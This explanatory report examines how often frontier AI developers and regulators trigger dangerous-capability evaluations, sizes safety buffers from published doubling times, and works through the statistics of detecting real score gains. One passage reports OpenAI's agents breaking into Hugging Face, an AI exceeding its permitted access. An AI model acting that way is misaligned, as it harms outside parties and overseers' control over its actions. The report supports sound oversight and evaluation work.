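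OpenAI uses a similar two-stage design. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), certain scores on automated tests suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold, and slower expert-led investigations then check the finding. The 2026 assessment of a model called Astra shows how long this can take. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reported that the company had concluded the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI then ran further evaluations and announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1, more than three weeks later, that the model met the threshold.

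A screening test can't detect an ability it doesn't cover, so tests of coding and general science may show no change when a model has learned to solve a specific problem in growing a virus. Poor elicitation can also keep a score below the trigger. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low, but the highest estimates of chain of thought's value in the 2023 survey exceeded a fourfold step. Leaving such a technique out of a screening test could therefore delay the full evaluation that would have revealed the mistake.

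### Releases, wider access and other events

An event trigger calls for a new evaluation when people could do more with a model, even if its abilities haven't changed. A model that a hundred researchers use in a sealed environment becomes more dangerous when millions of people can access it. Testing just before a release also gives the developer a last chance to withhold the model or strengthen its safeguards. Once people outside the company have downloaded the model's weights, the developer can't get them back if a later test goes badly.

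OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. Researchers first train and test a model in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally OpenAI gives access to people and organisations outside the company. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The review before internal use matters because staff may work with a model for months before the public sees it.

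A developer can also treat continuing a training run as a trigger. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move the trigger closer to the point where many post-training gains arise. OpenAI describes a full safety case, which is a detailed argument supported by evidence, as a goal to work towards, and presents its guidelines as an early version.

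Event triggers miss gains that build up between events. A model released in January may be much more capable in June because outsiders have built a better scaffold for it, even though its developer has released nothing new. The developer also has some control over what counts as an event. It could split a large update into several small ones, none of which seems to need a new evaluation.

An incident can also trigger a new evaluation, but it gives no advance warning, because the model has already used the ability or someone has found it. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would have stopped offering a model to new customers if better elicitation showed it could pass a dangerous-capability test it had earlier failed. It would then have checked existing uses for serious risks. This is a useful backstop for mistakes in earlier tests.

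### From testing to reporting at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy has changed the most visibly, and its published versions show how a schedule of tests became a schedule of reports.

| Version | Trigger | What Anthropic must produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Effective compute grows fourfold, even during training, or three months pass | A dangerous-capability evaluation |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Effective compute grows fourfold, six months of enhancements accumulate, or the officer in charge of the policy decides | A full assessment and decision, ideally within about a month |
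| 3.4 (July 2026) | Three to six months pass | A public Risk Report |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic publicly releases a model that it finds significantly more capable than those whose risks it has analysed in public | A published analysis of that model's risks |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | A published analysis within 30 days |

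Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in October 2024, extended the time limit from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. According to its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic had also completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It said the delay had given its teams time to improve elicitation, and that the definition of the interval had been ambiguous.

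A three-day delay is unlikely to have affected anyone's safety, but the case is evidence that a short deadline can make evaluations less thorough. The same review found that evaluations on the three-month schedule lacked some elicitation techniques, which can raise a model's score. Longer intervals give teams time to include these techniques, but they also let more progress build up before the next test. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether six months was the right compromise, because the company was judging its own performance and gave no measurements of how much the extra time improved the results.

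The larger change came with version 3.0 in February 2026, a complete rewrite that introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic describes the dangers of its models, its safeguards and its reasons for continuing to develop and release them. It dropped the fourfold trigger and the six-month limit on testing. A Risk Report must still include capability evaluations of each model it covers, but version 3.4 sets no maximum age for them, so Anthropic could in principle publish a report on time with results that were several months old.

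The reports also cover more than a test schedule could. Anthropic must consider how a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards combine to produce risk. It must also review any decisions since the last report to start using certain powerful models internally, and explain whether they still look reasonable. The change fits a problem Anthropic had already described in February 2026, when it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. If test results are no longer clear, running tests on a fixed date is less useful, and a company has to rely more on the argument it builds from all its evidence.

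Version 3.4 allows some new delays. A Risk Report covers Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model that enters internal use just after that date might not appear in a report for about seven months. The requirement for a separate analysis within 30 days is meant to catch the most serious cases, but the 30 days begin only when Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks, so being slow to recognise a gain also delays the analysis. The 30-day rule applies to risks from misaligned models and automated research. A large gain in biological abilities would not trigger it on its own, though it could require a separate analysis when the model was released publicly.

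The baseline for these separate analyses has also changed since version 2.2. Anthropic now compares a model with every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, including in system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's tests and safeguards. A series of small improvements, each with its own system card, might therefore never count as a significant step. The regular Risk Report limits this problem because it must cover all publicly deployed models, however gradually they improved.

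### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also replaced numerical triggers with descriptive ones. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under its September 2025 framework, which contains neither figure, it carries out a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model and repeats it for later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

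OpenAI dropped its 2x rule in the 2025 framework. It now evaluates frontier models that it plans to release, and agents that substantially advance what AI can do, even if only its own staff use them. It also evaluates a model when it significantly changes the conditions of use, for instance by letting customers fine-tune the model, or when a minor update brings an unexpectedly large gain. Detecting such a gain requires testing minor updates too.

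The new wording covers some cases that a compute factor misses. For example, a model can become more dangerous when users gain the ability to fine-tune it, even if the developer spends no more compute on training. But "materially better" doesn't specify how large an improvement must be, so two evaluators could disagree about whether the same 5-point rise in a score calls for a new assessment. With a 4x compute factor, they would at least be arguing about a measured quantity on the same scale.

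OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the decision to Astra nearing the critical hacking threshold. The breach occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On September 1 OpenAI still applied the existing framework to Astra, and later that month it said it was working on a framework to codify its new training practices. *Safety*, OpenAI's list of its safety publications, shows no new Preparedness Framework between October 7 and November 9, 2026. The stage-by-stage reviews OpenAI described on November 18 are therefore a better guide to its current practice than the 2025 text alone, but they give no interval for testing a model that stays at the same stage.

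### Triggers in law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers base the timing of the light evaluations mentioned earlier on time, training compute, stages of development, the number or type of users, computation per answer, or the tools and permissions a model has. Each developer chooses its own trigger points and has to justify them in its safety framework. The options are broad enough to cover most of the gains from post-training, but a developer that chose its trigger points badly could still miss some.

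The code is stricter about Model Reports, in which developers explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable. Developers must update a report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously weakened this explanation. Examples include further post-training, new tools and more computation per answer. A developer that makes such a change itself must finish a new assessment and update the report before putting the changed model on the market. If the change comes from elsewhere, the developer must do this within a reasonable time after learning of the problem.

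A developer must also send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. Exceptions include when the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed, or when a more capable model will replace it within a month. The first exception makes sense for a model with fixed weights that nobody has learned to use better. It is harder to apply when outsiders have published a new scaffold, because the developer may need to test the model with that scaffold before saying that nothing has changed.

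California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The act doesn't give a percentage or compute factor for "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so the public can compare the stated method with what the developers do.

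SB 53 also covers unreleased models. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. As in Anthropic's current policy, the fixed interval applies to disclosure, so it does not by itself require new capability tests.

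In this act, compute instead helps decide which developers the law covers, with a threshold of 10^26 operations that includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore come under the law through post-training, but further growth in compute does not then automatically require another evaluation. Companies have started to separate their legal duties from their own safety policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the California and EU rules, but it still bases its decisions on its Preparedness Framework.

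### Leaving the schedule to judgement

The best argument for flexible schedules is that no fixed number suits every model. A fourfold rise in effective compute may be harmless in a model far below a threshold but far too much in one just beneath it. Anthropic allowed for this in version 2.2, where the officer in charge could order a full assessment at any time, so judgement could make testing more frequent as well as less frequent. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

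A flexible rule also lets evaluators focus on the models they expect to be dangerous. A team that has to test a biology model, a coding agent and several minor updates by the same date may test them all badly. With more freedom, it could screen the minor updates and spend two months on the model that worried it most. Fixed methods can also become obsolete. Anthropic stopped requiring its board to approve tests in advance partly because its most accurate tests changed so often.

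The people making these judgements work for a company that wants to release its models, and terms such as "significantly more capable" leave them room to choose a convenient answer. Outsiders usually can't see the test scores that would show whether that answer was reasonable. Anthropic could report its three-day overrun as a breach because its policy set a specific time limit instead of promising only to test regularly.

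*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's comparison of OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 texts, describes a related trade-off, in which a company understands the problem better than before but promises less that others can check. The critic considered the newer framework more sensibly structured and clearer about how evaluations and safeguards fit together. But the critic thought it was not much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards generally did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards would work.

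In its 2025 assessment of company frameworks, SaferAI expected companies to specify how often they evaluate their models, and it gave Amazon a zero for promising only "ongoing" evaluations. Accounting for post-training enhancements is a separate question, since a company could test every month and still use outdated prompts and tools. The zero is best read as a finding about what Amazon has committed to, because a score for a written policy doesn't measure how often a company actually tests. Amazon might evaluate its models every week, and another company might name a precise interval but run weak tests.

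Combining judgement with a fixed deadline would keep most of the benefits of both. Evaluators could test early if a screening score or a planned change worried them, but they couldn't put the test off indefinitely. SB 53 uses a version of this for reporting by letting developers choose their own schedule but requiring them to tell a public office what it is. For capability tests, an outside reviewer would also need to see enough of the results to judge whether the company should have acted sooner. Anthropic plans to commission a third-party compliance review about once a year, but the review will focus on whether the company followed its procedures, not on whether its conclusions were right.

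## Safety buffers between evaluations

A developer relies on an evaluation result until it has the next one. If a test in January finds that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, the finding describes the model in January, with the tools and prompts that the evaluators had then. The developer may still be using that finding in June to justify its safeguards. That is reasonable only if the safety buffer, the distance between the model's capabilities in January and the capability threshold, was so large that nothing likely to happen by June could take the model across it.

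### How large the buffer has to be

Suppose a developer starts a test every T months, and each test takes L months from when the evaluators copy the model to when the developer has a result. If one test starts in month 0, the next starts in month T and its result arrives in month T + L. Until then, the developer has no result for any version of the model newer than the month 0 copy, so each result has to hold for T + L months after the evaluators copy the model.

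If capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^((T+L)/d) in that time. The evaluators may also have failed to bring out everything the model could do, or outsiders may find better techniques later. Let e be the factor by which better elicitation could raise the result. The buffer B is the threshold divided by the measured capability, and the model stays below the threshold if:

B ≥ e · 2^((T + L)/d)

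This formula is an illustration and does not come from any company's policy. The values T = 6 and L = 1 match the time limits in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. The value e = 1.5 is an assumption. With a doubling time of seven months, capability doubles once during the period the result has to hold, so the buffer must be 1.5 × 2, or 3.0x. It rises to 5.0x if capability doubles every four months and to 7.9x if it doubles every 89 days. If the threshold were the ability to do tasks that take a person 30 hours, the longest tasks the model could do when tested would have to take a person at most about 10, 6 and 4 hours respectively.

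A developer with a fixed buffer can instead work out how often it needs to test:

T ≤ d · log₂(B/e) − L

With a four-month doubling time, the longest safe interval between tests is 8.7 months for a model with an 8x buffer below the threshold, 4.7 months with a 4x buffer, and about 20 days with a 2x buffer. With a buffer below about 1.8x, no schedule is frequent enough, because the model could cross the threshold while evaluators were still testing it.

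*When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) proposes running automated checks more often as a model in training approaches the performance of the previous best model, and stopping training automatically if the checks find a sudden jump. The frequency of checks depends on how close the model is to the best existing model, not how close it is to a dangerous ability, so the rule would need a second measure to serve as a safety buffer.

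More frequent testing reduces the buffer but can't remove it. With a four-month doubling time, moving from six-monthly tests to continuous ones would lower the required buffer from 5.0x to 1.8x if each test still took a month. Most of the remaining buffer would be the allowance for elicitation, e, which doesn't depend on the schedule. If e were 3 instead of 1.5, a developer with a 4x buffer would have to test every 20 days, and if e were 4, no interval would be short enough. A developer that tests every week with poor prompts and tools could therefore need a larger buffer than one that tests thoroughly every few months.

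### Published doubling times

The shortest of the three doubling times comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR found that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days (about seven months) since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The four-month figure comes from Newsroom America's report on METR's November 2026 update. METR had added new tasks by then, so the difference between 89 days and four months isn't good evidence of a slowdown.

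Changing the tasks can affect the estimate considerably. For the January version, METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days because the estimates for older models went down and those for newer ones went up. In the example above, this would raise the required buffer from 3.7x to 4.6x, even though the models had not changed. METR's confidence interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, which gives a buffer of 3.8x to 6.0x.

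Estimates for hacking have also changed quickly. In its first major report, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of some cybersecurity tasks AI could do alone was doubling roughly every eight months, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* dates that estimate to November 2025 and gives a newer one, from February 2026, of 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI did not know whether they marked a new, faster trend. The two estimates differ slightly in what they cover. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI as saying that the newer one applies to an 80% success rate with a fixed limit on how much text a model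 could use, while the older one applied to both 50% and 80% success rates.

A separate study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models on offensive hacking with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study found these capabilities doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

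The table applies the two formulas to these estimates, with one month of testing and e = 1.5 throughout.

| Doubling time | What it describes | Buffer for tests every six months | Longest interval with a 4x buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Cybersecurity tasks, AISI, November 2025 | 2.8x | 10.3 months |
| 7 months | Mostly software tasks since 2019, METR, January 2026 | 3.0x | 8.9 months |
| 5.7 months | Offensive hacking since 2024, Lyptus Research, as reported by The Decoder | 3.5x | 7.1 months |
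| 4.7 months | Cybersecurity tasks since late 2024, AISI, February 2026 | 4.2x | 5.7 months |
| 4 months | METR's November 2026 update, as reported by Newsroom America | 5.0x | 4.7 months |
| 89 days | Mostly software tasks since 2024, METR, January 2026 | 7.9x | 3.1 months |

A six-month interval is short enough for the first three estimates but too long for the others. Underestimating the pace of capability gains can also make a buffer run out early. A developer that set a 2.8x buffer in November 2025, using AISI's estimate at the time, would have expected it to last seven months. At the pace AISI estimated three months later, it would have lasted about four. A careful developer would add a margin for error in the doubling time or recalculate the buffer whenever the estimate changed.

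The error could also go the other way. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a blog post on the January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on compute. This is plausible because a company can't keep multiplying one part of its budget once that part is large. But METR later estimated that Anthropic's rate of improvement had roughly doubled by October 2026, which suggests that planning a smaller buffer because of an expected slowdown would be risky.

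### What the doubling times leave out

All of these trends describe successive new models from several companies, not improvements to a single model. A model that METR measured in February won't have twice the time horizon in June just because newer models do. For a released model, the right value of d is the doubling time of the gains from post-training enhancements alone, and nobody has a good estimate of it. Davidson and colleagues suggested tracking these gains over time, partly to help developers design safety buffers, but there was too little data for Eli and Joel to make a reliable forecast.

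The trend across models is more relevant when a developer uses one full evaluation to cover several releases, as version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed. Even then, the trend is an average over many models, and one company's next model could improve by much more. The trend also includes some improvements in elicitation, because evaluators tend to give newer models better scaffolds. To avoid counting these improvements twice, e should cover only what a skilled outsider could add beyond the evaluators' own methods.

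The abilities that matter most for safety may start at different levels from software skills and grow at different rates. Lyptus Research found that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half of the time on hacking tasks that take experts about three hours. METR estimated that the same model's time horizon on METR's tasks was about 12 hours. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. None of the doubling times in the table describes work on biological or chemical weapons, so applying one of them to a biological threshold would be a guess.

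### Headroom in Anthropic's policies

In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic aimed to design tests that would set off an alarm while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the level of concern. Since it tested after every fourfold increase, a model that just avoided the alarm in one test would still be a factor of 1.5 below that level at the next. The buffer was meant to let training continue while the evaluators worked.

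In the hypothetical 100-day training run described earlier, effective compute reaches 4x on day 25 and 6x on day 38, so evaluators would have less than two weeks before the buffer ends. Anthropic expected that serious evaluations could take a long time because they would probably require fine-tuning. It suggested that more dangerous models might need a test after every twofold increase. In the same run, that would leave 25 days between the first test and the end of the buffer.

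These factors can't be compared with those in the table above, because a sixfold increase in effective compute doesn't necessarily produce a sixfold increase in time horizon. The formula still works with effective compute as the scale. Anthropic's example of a baseline pace is ninefold growth a year. At that pace, tests every six months would need a buffer of 5.4x, just under the 6x Anthropic chose. At twice that pace, even tests every three months would need 6.5x.

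Anthropic also included a safety margin in its definition of a dangerous model. A model counted as having reached the next safety level if further post-training could bring it to that level for less than 1% of the cost of the original training. Most of the fine-tuning in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues would have met that limit. But the definition covered only the best techniques known at the time, so it made no allowance for later discoveries.

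Version 2.2 of the policy dealt with later discoveries more directly by requiring Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible enhancements, defined as techniques available to a moderately resourced group. This headroom was for the months after a test, when a customer might modify the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service or someone might steal it and improve it. Techniques that needed confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure did not count, so the headroom would not cover a government that improved a stolen model with classified data.

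The evaluators also had to forecast informally how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve (e in the formula) and how well the model would do on the same tasks when the next round of testing began (the growth term). Anthropic described both forecasts as open research questions and acknowledged that estimating the effect of future enhancements was very difficult. It wanted to improve the forecasts until it could rely on them for judgements about risk, which implies that it could not yet do so in 2025.

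Anthropic's option to limit further training near a threshold restricts growth directly instead of shortening the time between tests. If a model is 2x below a threshold and e is 1.5, it has room to grow only 1.33x before the next result, so a fourfold increase in capability would take it far past the threshold. Limiting training is also more reliable than forecasting, because the developer controls how much it trains but not what outsiders discover.

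The main sections of version 3.4, from July 2026, set no numerical buffer. Anthropic explains that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Without such evaluations, it is also hard to say how far below the threshold a model is.

### Thresholds without a scale

The buffer condition assumes that capability and the threshold are measured on the same numerical scale. Task length works well for this, because a ten-hour task is twice as long as a five-hour one. But some thresholds have no obvious unit, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. If a model scores 40% on a virology test, nobody can say whether it is a factor of two or ten below that threshold, or has already crossed it.

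Safety buffers are hard to size partly because a harmful project may have several steps, all of which have to succeed. Suppose a weapon requires five steps and a model can guide a novice through four of them. Judging by its score, the model might seem to be 80% of the way to the threshold. If the fifth step depends on information that the model could find with a better search tool, it might cross the threshold within a week. If the step depends on a manual skill that text can't teach, the model might stay below the threshold for years. The score would be the same in both cases, so a buffer based on it would be far too small in the first and unnecessarily large in the second.

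Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is one of the few with numbers. Under version 3.4, a model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress reaches twice the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible main cause. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace in October 2026 ranges from well below a doubling to well above it. METR used a different baseline and measured only well-defined tasks, so its estimate doesn't show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. But the wide range illustrates that an estimate can be too uncertain to place a model on either side of a threshold, let alone a known distance below it.

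Time horizons have the same problem at the top of the range. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, but the upper limit is 66 hours, which is 5.5 times as long. A developer that wanted to be safe even if the upper limit were correct would use up a 5.0x buffer before allowing for any growth. More and longer tasks would narrow the range, but models may improve faster than evaluators can write new tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of 228 tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do most of them.

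### Early-warning tasks

A developer can avoid measuring the distance by using early-warning tasks, which a model should be able to do some time before it becomes dangerous. The developer then needs to know only that the model will pass these tasks first and that the gap will leave enough time to act. Anthropic built its 2023 buffer this way, using the self-copying tasks described earlier. Davidson and colleagues described the same approach as lowering the success rate at which a task counts as passed, or the number of tasks a model must pass.

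Version 2.2 used an early warning for both of its thresholds on automated AI research. If a model could not independently do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic considered both thresholds ruled out. Once a model could do them, Anthropic would begin testing for the full thresholds and publish an update, and it aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly so, by then. This reasoning is persuasive for AI research because a model that can't finish a day's programming is very unlikely to be able to do a researcher's whole job. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a model might fail a chosen laboratory task and still give a novice dangerous help in another way.

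The time gained depends on the gap between the warning and the threshold. Suppose the warning comes when a model can do eight-hour tasks and the threshold corresponds to 40-hour tasks. This fivefold gap gives the developer about 16 months if the time horizon doubles every seven months, nine months if it doubles every four months, and less than seven months if it doubles every 89 days. Using early-warning tasks therefore still requires a scale for judging how far apart the two abilities are, although a rough estimate may be enough if the gap is wide.

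The evidence for that judgement may not be available to outsiders. Anthropic called its 2023 alarm level, passing half of the self-copying tasks, a conservative choice and did not describe it as the result of measuring a sixfold difference in compute. A commentator in *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* could only guess that the company's later "yellow line" tests were at least 6x below the "red line" of real concern.

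An early warning also stops being informative once models have passed it. In January 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, within the range of Anthropic's early-warning tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed that range in February. METR's tasks differ from Anthropic's, but the results suggest that the warning had nearly stopped being informative less than a year after version 2.2 took effect. A developer then needs another warning between the first one and the threshold, because continuous monitoring would otherwise only confirm every week that the model could still do the easier tasks.

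### The cost of acting early

A developer that uses a large buffer or an easy warning task will sometimes treat a safe model as dangerous. Anthropic accepted this in version 2.2, which required it to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic expected that there might be a substantial period in which it could not rule out the risk, even though a model was not demonstrably close to the threshold.

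Acting early has drawbacks. Anthropic expected the stronger security standard to require about 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security and related tasks. If it could not put all the required safeguards in place immediately, its temporary options included blocking some of a model's answers or substituting a weaker model in a particular field. Such restrictions could affect a vaccine researcher as well as someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic would also have had to pause training any equally capable or stronger model until its security was adequate.

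If measured capability doubles every four months and a developer runs a month-long test every six months, the buffer condition gives a buffer of 5.0x. Measured capability would take about nine months to grow by that factor, so the developer could have safeguards in place up to nine months before the score reached the threshold. With monthly tests that took two weeks each, the buffer would fall to 1.9x and the safeguards would come at most about four months early. More frequent testing can therefore reduce unnecessary restrictions as well as risk, provided that the faster tests are as accurate as the slower ones.

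A developer that has set off its own alarm has a reason to decide that the test was wrong. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would have paused training after an alarm if the necessary safeguards were not ready. If an investigation found that the buffer was larger than 6x and that the model was not close to being dangerous, Anthropic could write new tests, update the policy and continue. This is sensible when a test is too cautious. But the decision would be made inside a company that wanted to resume training, and repeated corrections could use up the buffer while the stated factor stayed the same. An outside review of each correction would reduce that risk.

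Davidson and colleagues suggested another way to use a smaller buffer. A developer could monitor how customers use and modify a model, then block a risky enhancement before it added much capability. This would be less restrictive than treating every customer as a threat, and it could respond to techniques that nobody had forecast. However, it works only while the developer controls access to the model. If someone steals the model or downloads its weights, the developer can no longer see or stop improvements, so it would need to have the full buffer in place before that happened.

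## Telling a real gain from noise

A model that scores 50% on a test one week and 54% the next may have improved, or it may have had easier questions or better luck. A developer that treats every rise as a gain will start many needless full evaluations, but one that dismisses small rises may miss real progress. The threshold for counting a rise as a gain should depend on how many questions the test has, whether both runs used the same ones, and how often the developer tests.

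### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that could have measured the same skill. The standard error is roughly how far a score typically falls from the one the model would get on the whole set. For questions with right or wrong answers, a score p on n questions has this standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

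With 200 questions and a score of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 points. If two runs use separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference between them is:

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The standard error of the difference is 5 points in this example. By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces a gap that large only 5% of the time. The two runs therefore have to differ by about 10 points to be significantly different, and a rise from 50% to 54% could easily be due to chance.

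A test that can confirm a 10-point gap will still miss many real 10-point gains. Chance makes the measured gap smaller than the true one about half the time, so the test would find such a gain only about half the time. The chance of detecting a real gain of a given size is the test's power. For 80% power at the 5% level, each run needs this many questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

Here δ is the gain the developer wants to detect, and V is the variance of the difference on a single question. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. With separate samples and scores near 50%, V is about 0.5, so detecting a gain of 3 points takes about 4,400 questions per run. Detecting half that gain would take four times as many.

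### Reusing the same questions

A developer can reduce the noise by giving both versions of a model the same questions and comparing the results question by question. Both versions tend to find the same questions hard, so the comparison cancels out much of the luck in choosing questions. V is then the share of questions on which the result changes, minus δ². If 9% of answers go from wrong to right and 6% go from right to wrong, the gain is 3 points and V is about 0.149. The developer then needs about 1,300 questions instead of 4,400. Miller's example uses different assumptions about the scores and gives 969 questions for the same gain. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new tests.

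In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) applied the paired method to 40 comparisons between openly available models on a public leaderboard. The median comparison needed 2.15 times fewer questions than with the unpaired formula. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is paired.) Even so, the benchmarks had too few questions to detect 11 of the 40 gaps with 80% power, including every gap of 2 points or less. They had enough to detect every gap above 5 points at that power.

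Kotawala also describes an easy mistake in this calculation. Some standard calculators give the sample size for one group in an unpaired comparison. If a tester only reduces that number to allow for the correlation between the two models' answers, the result is about half what it should be. For scores of 60% and 65% with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 questions instead of 1,028. Kotawala does not claim that published evaluations contain this error.

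Asking each question several times also reduces noise, because a model may get a question right once and wrong the next time. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest gain the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to 7.5. By the same formula, even unlimited attempts would lower it only to 6.6, because the remaining noise comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Doing so can change the score, and in one example it triples the part of the variance that repeated attempts can't remove.

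Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller found that the standard error for one Anthropic model was 0.44 points when all questions were treated as independent and 1.34 points after accounting for the shared passages.

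Kotawala found an even larger effect on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers 14 subjects. Detecting a 6.6-point gap between two models would take 432 questions if the questions were independent. Because the gap came mostly from a few subjects, allowing for the grouping by subject raises that number to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should examine such a pattern instead of treating it only as noise, since a model that has improved only in virology may matter more than one that has improved slightly in everything.

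### Two checkpoints on one attack range

Long agent tasks are expensive, so evaluators often have only a few attempts to compare. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by AISI, reports results on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. One checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, which finished in 6 of 10.

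Fisher's exact test is a suitable method for such small numbers. It assumes that the two checkpoints are equally capable and that the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts. The chance that the first checkpoint would get k of them is:

P(k) = C(10, k) · C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Summing P(k) over every split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 gives a p-value of 0.37, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in more than a third of such comparisons. The newer checkpoint would have had to finish nine times to reach the 5% level against 3 successes in 10.

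AISI tested each checkpoint ten times on a range with the same name, allowing up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. It does not say whether the range stayed the same, or whether a better scaffold accounts for some of the extra successes.

The high p-value is not evidence that the checkpoints were equally capable. If their true success rates were 30% and 60%, an exact test with ten attempts per checkpoint would detect a significant difference only about 12% of the time. Detecting that difference 80% of the time would require about 40 attempts per checkpoint by the sample-size formula, and somewhat more with an exact test.

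Results on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, also support a real gain. The earlier checkpoint could not complete it, and the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, an exact test combining the two ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what leading AI can do. That is probably right, but the completion counts alone are weak evidence for it.

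Comparing the number of steps completed in each attempt would use more of the data than counting completed attacks. But the 320 steps in ten attempts would not be 320 independent results, because an attempt that gets stuck early also misses the steps that follow. If a developer only needs to know whether a model can complete the attack, three successes from the first checkpoint are enough.

The 5% level is a convention, and a developer might accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer gains. A one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, would give a p-value of 0.18 for The Last Ones, low enough to trigger a full evaluation if the threshold were 0.20. A threshold that loose would be hard to use every week because of the false alarms.

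### Testing every week

If a developer runs m independent tests on a model that hasn't changed, and each has a false-alarm rate of α, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − α)^m

If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in half a year of weekly tests is 1 − 0.95^26, or about 74%. With a 20% rate, it is 99.7%. A developer that tests five separate abilities every week runs 130 tests in half a year, so a false alarm is almost certain even at the 5% rate.

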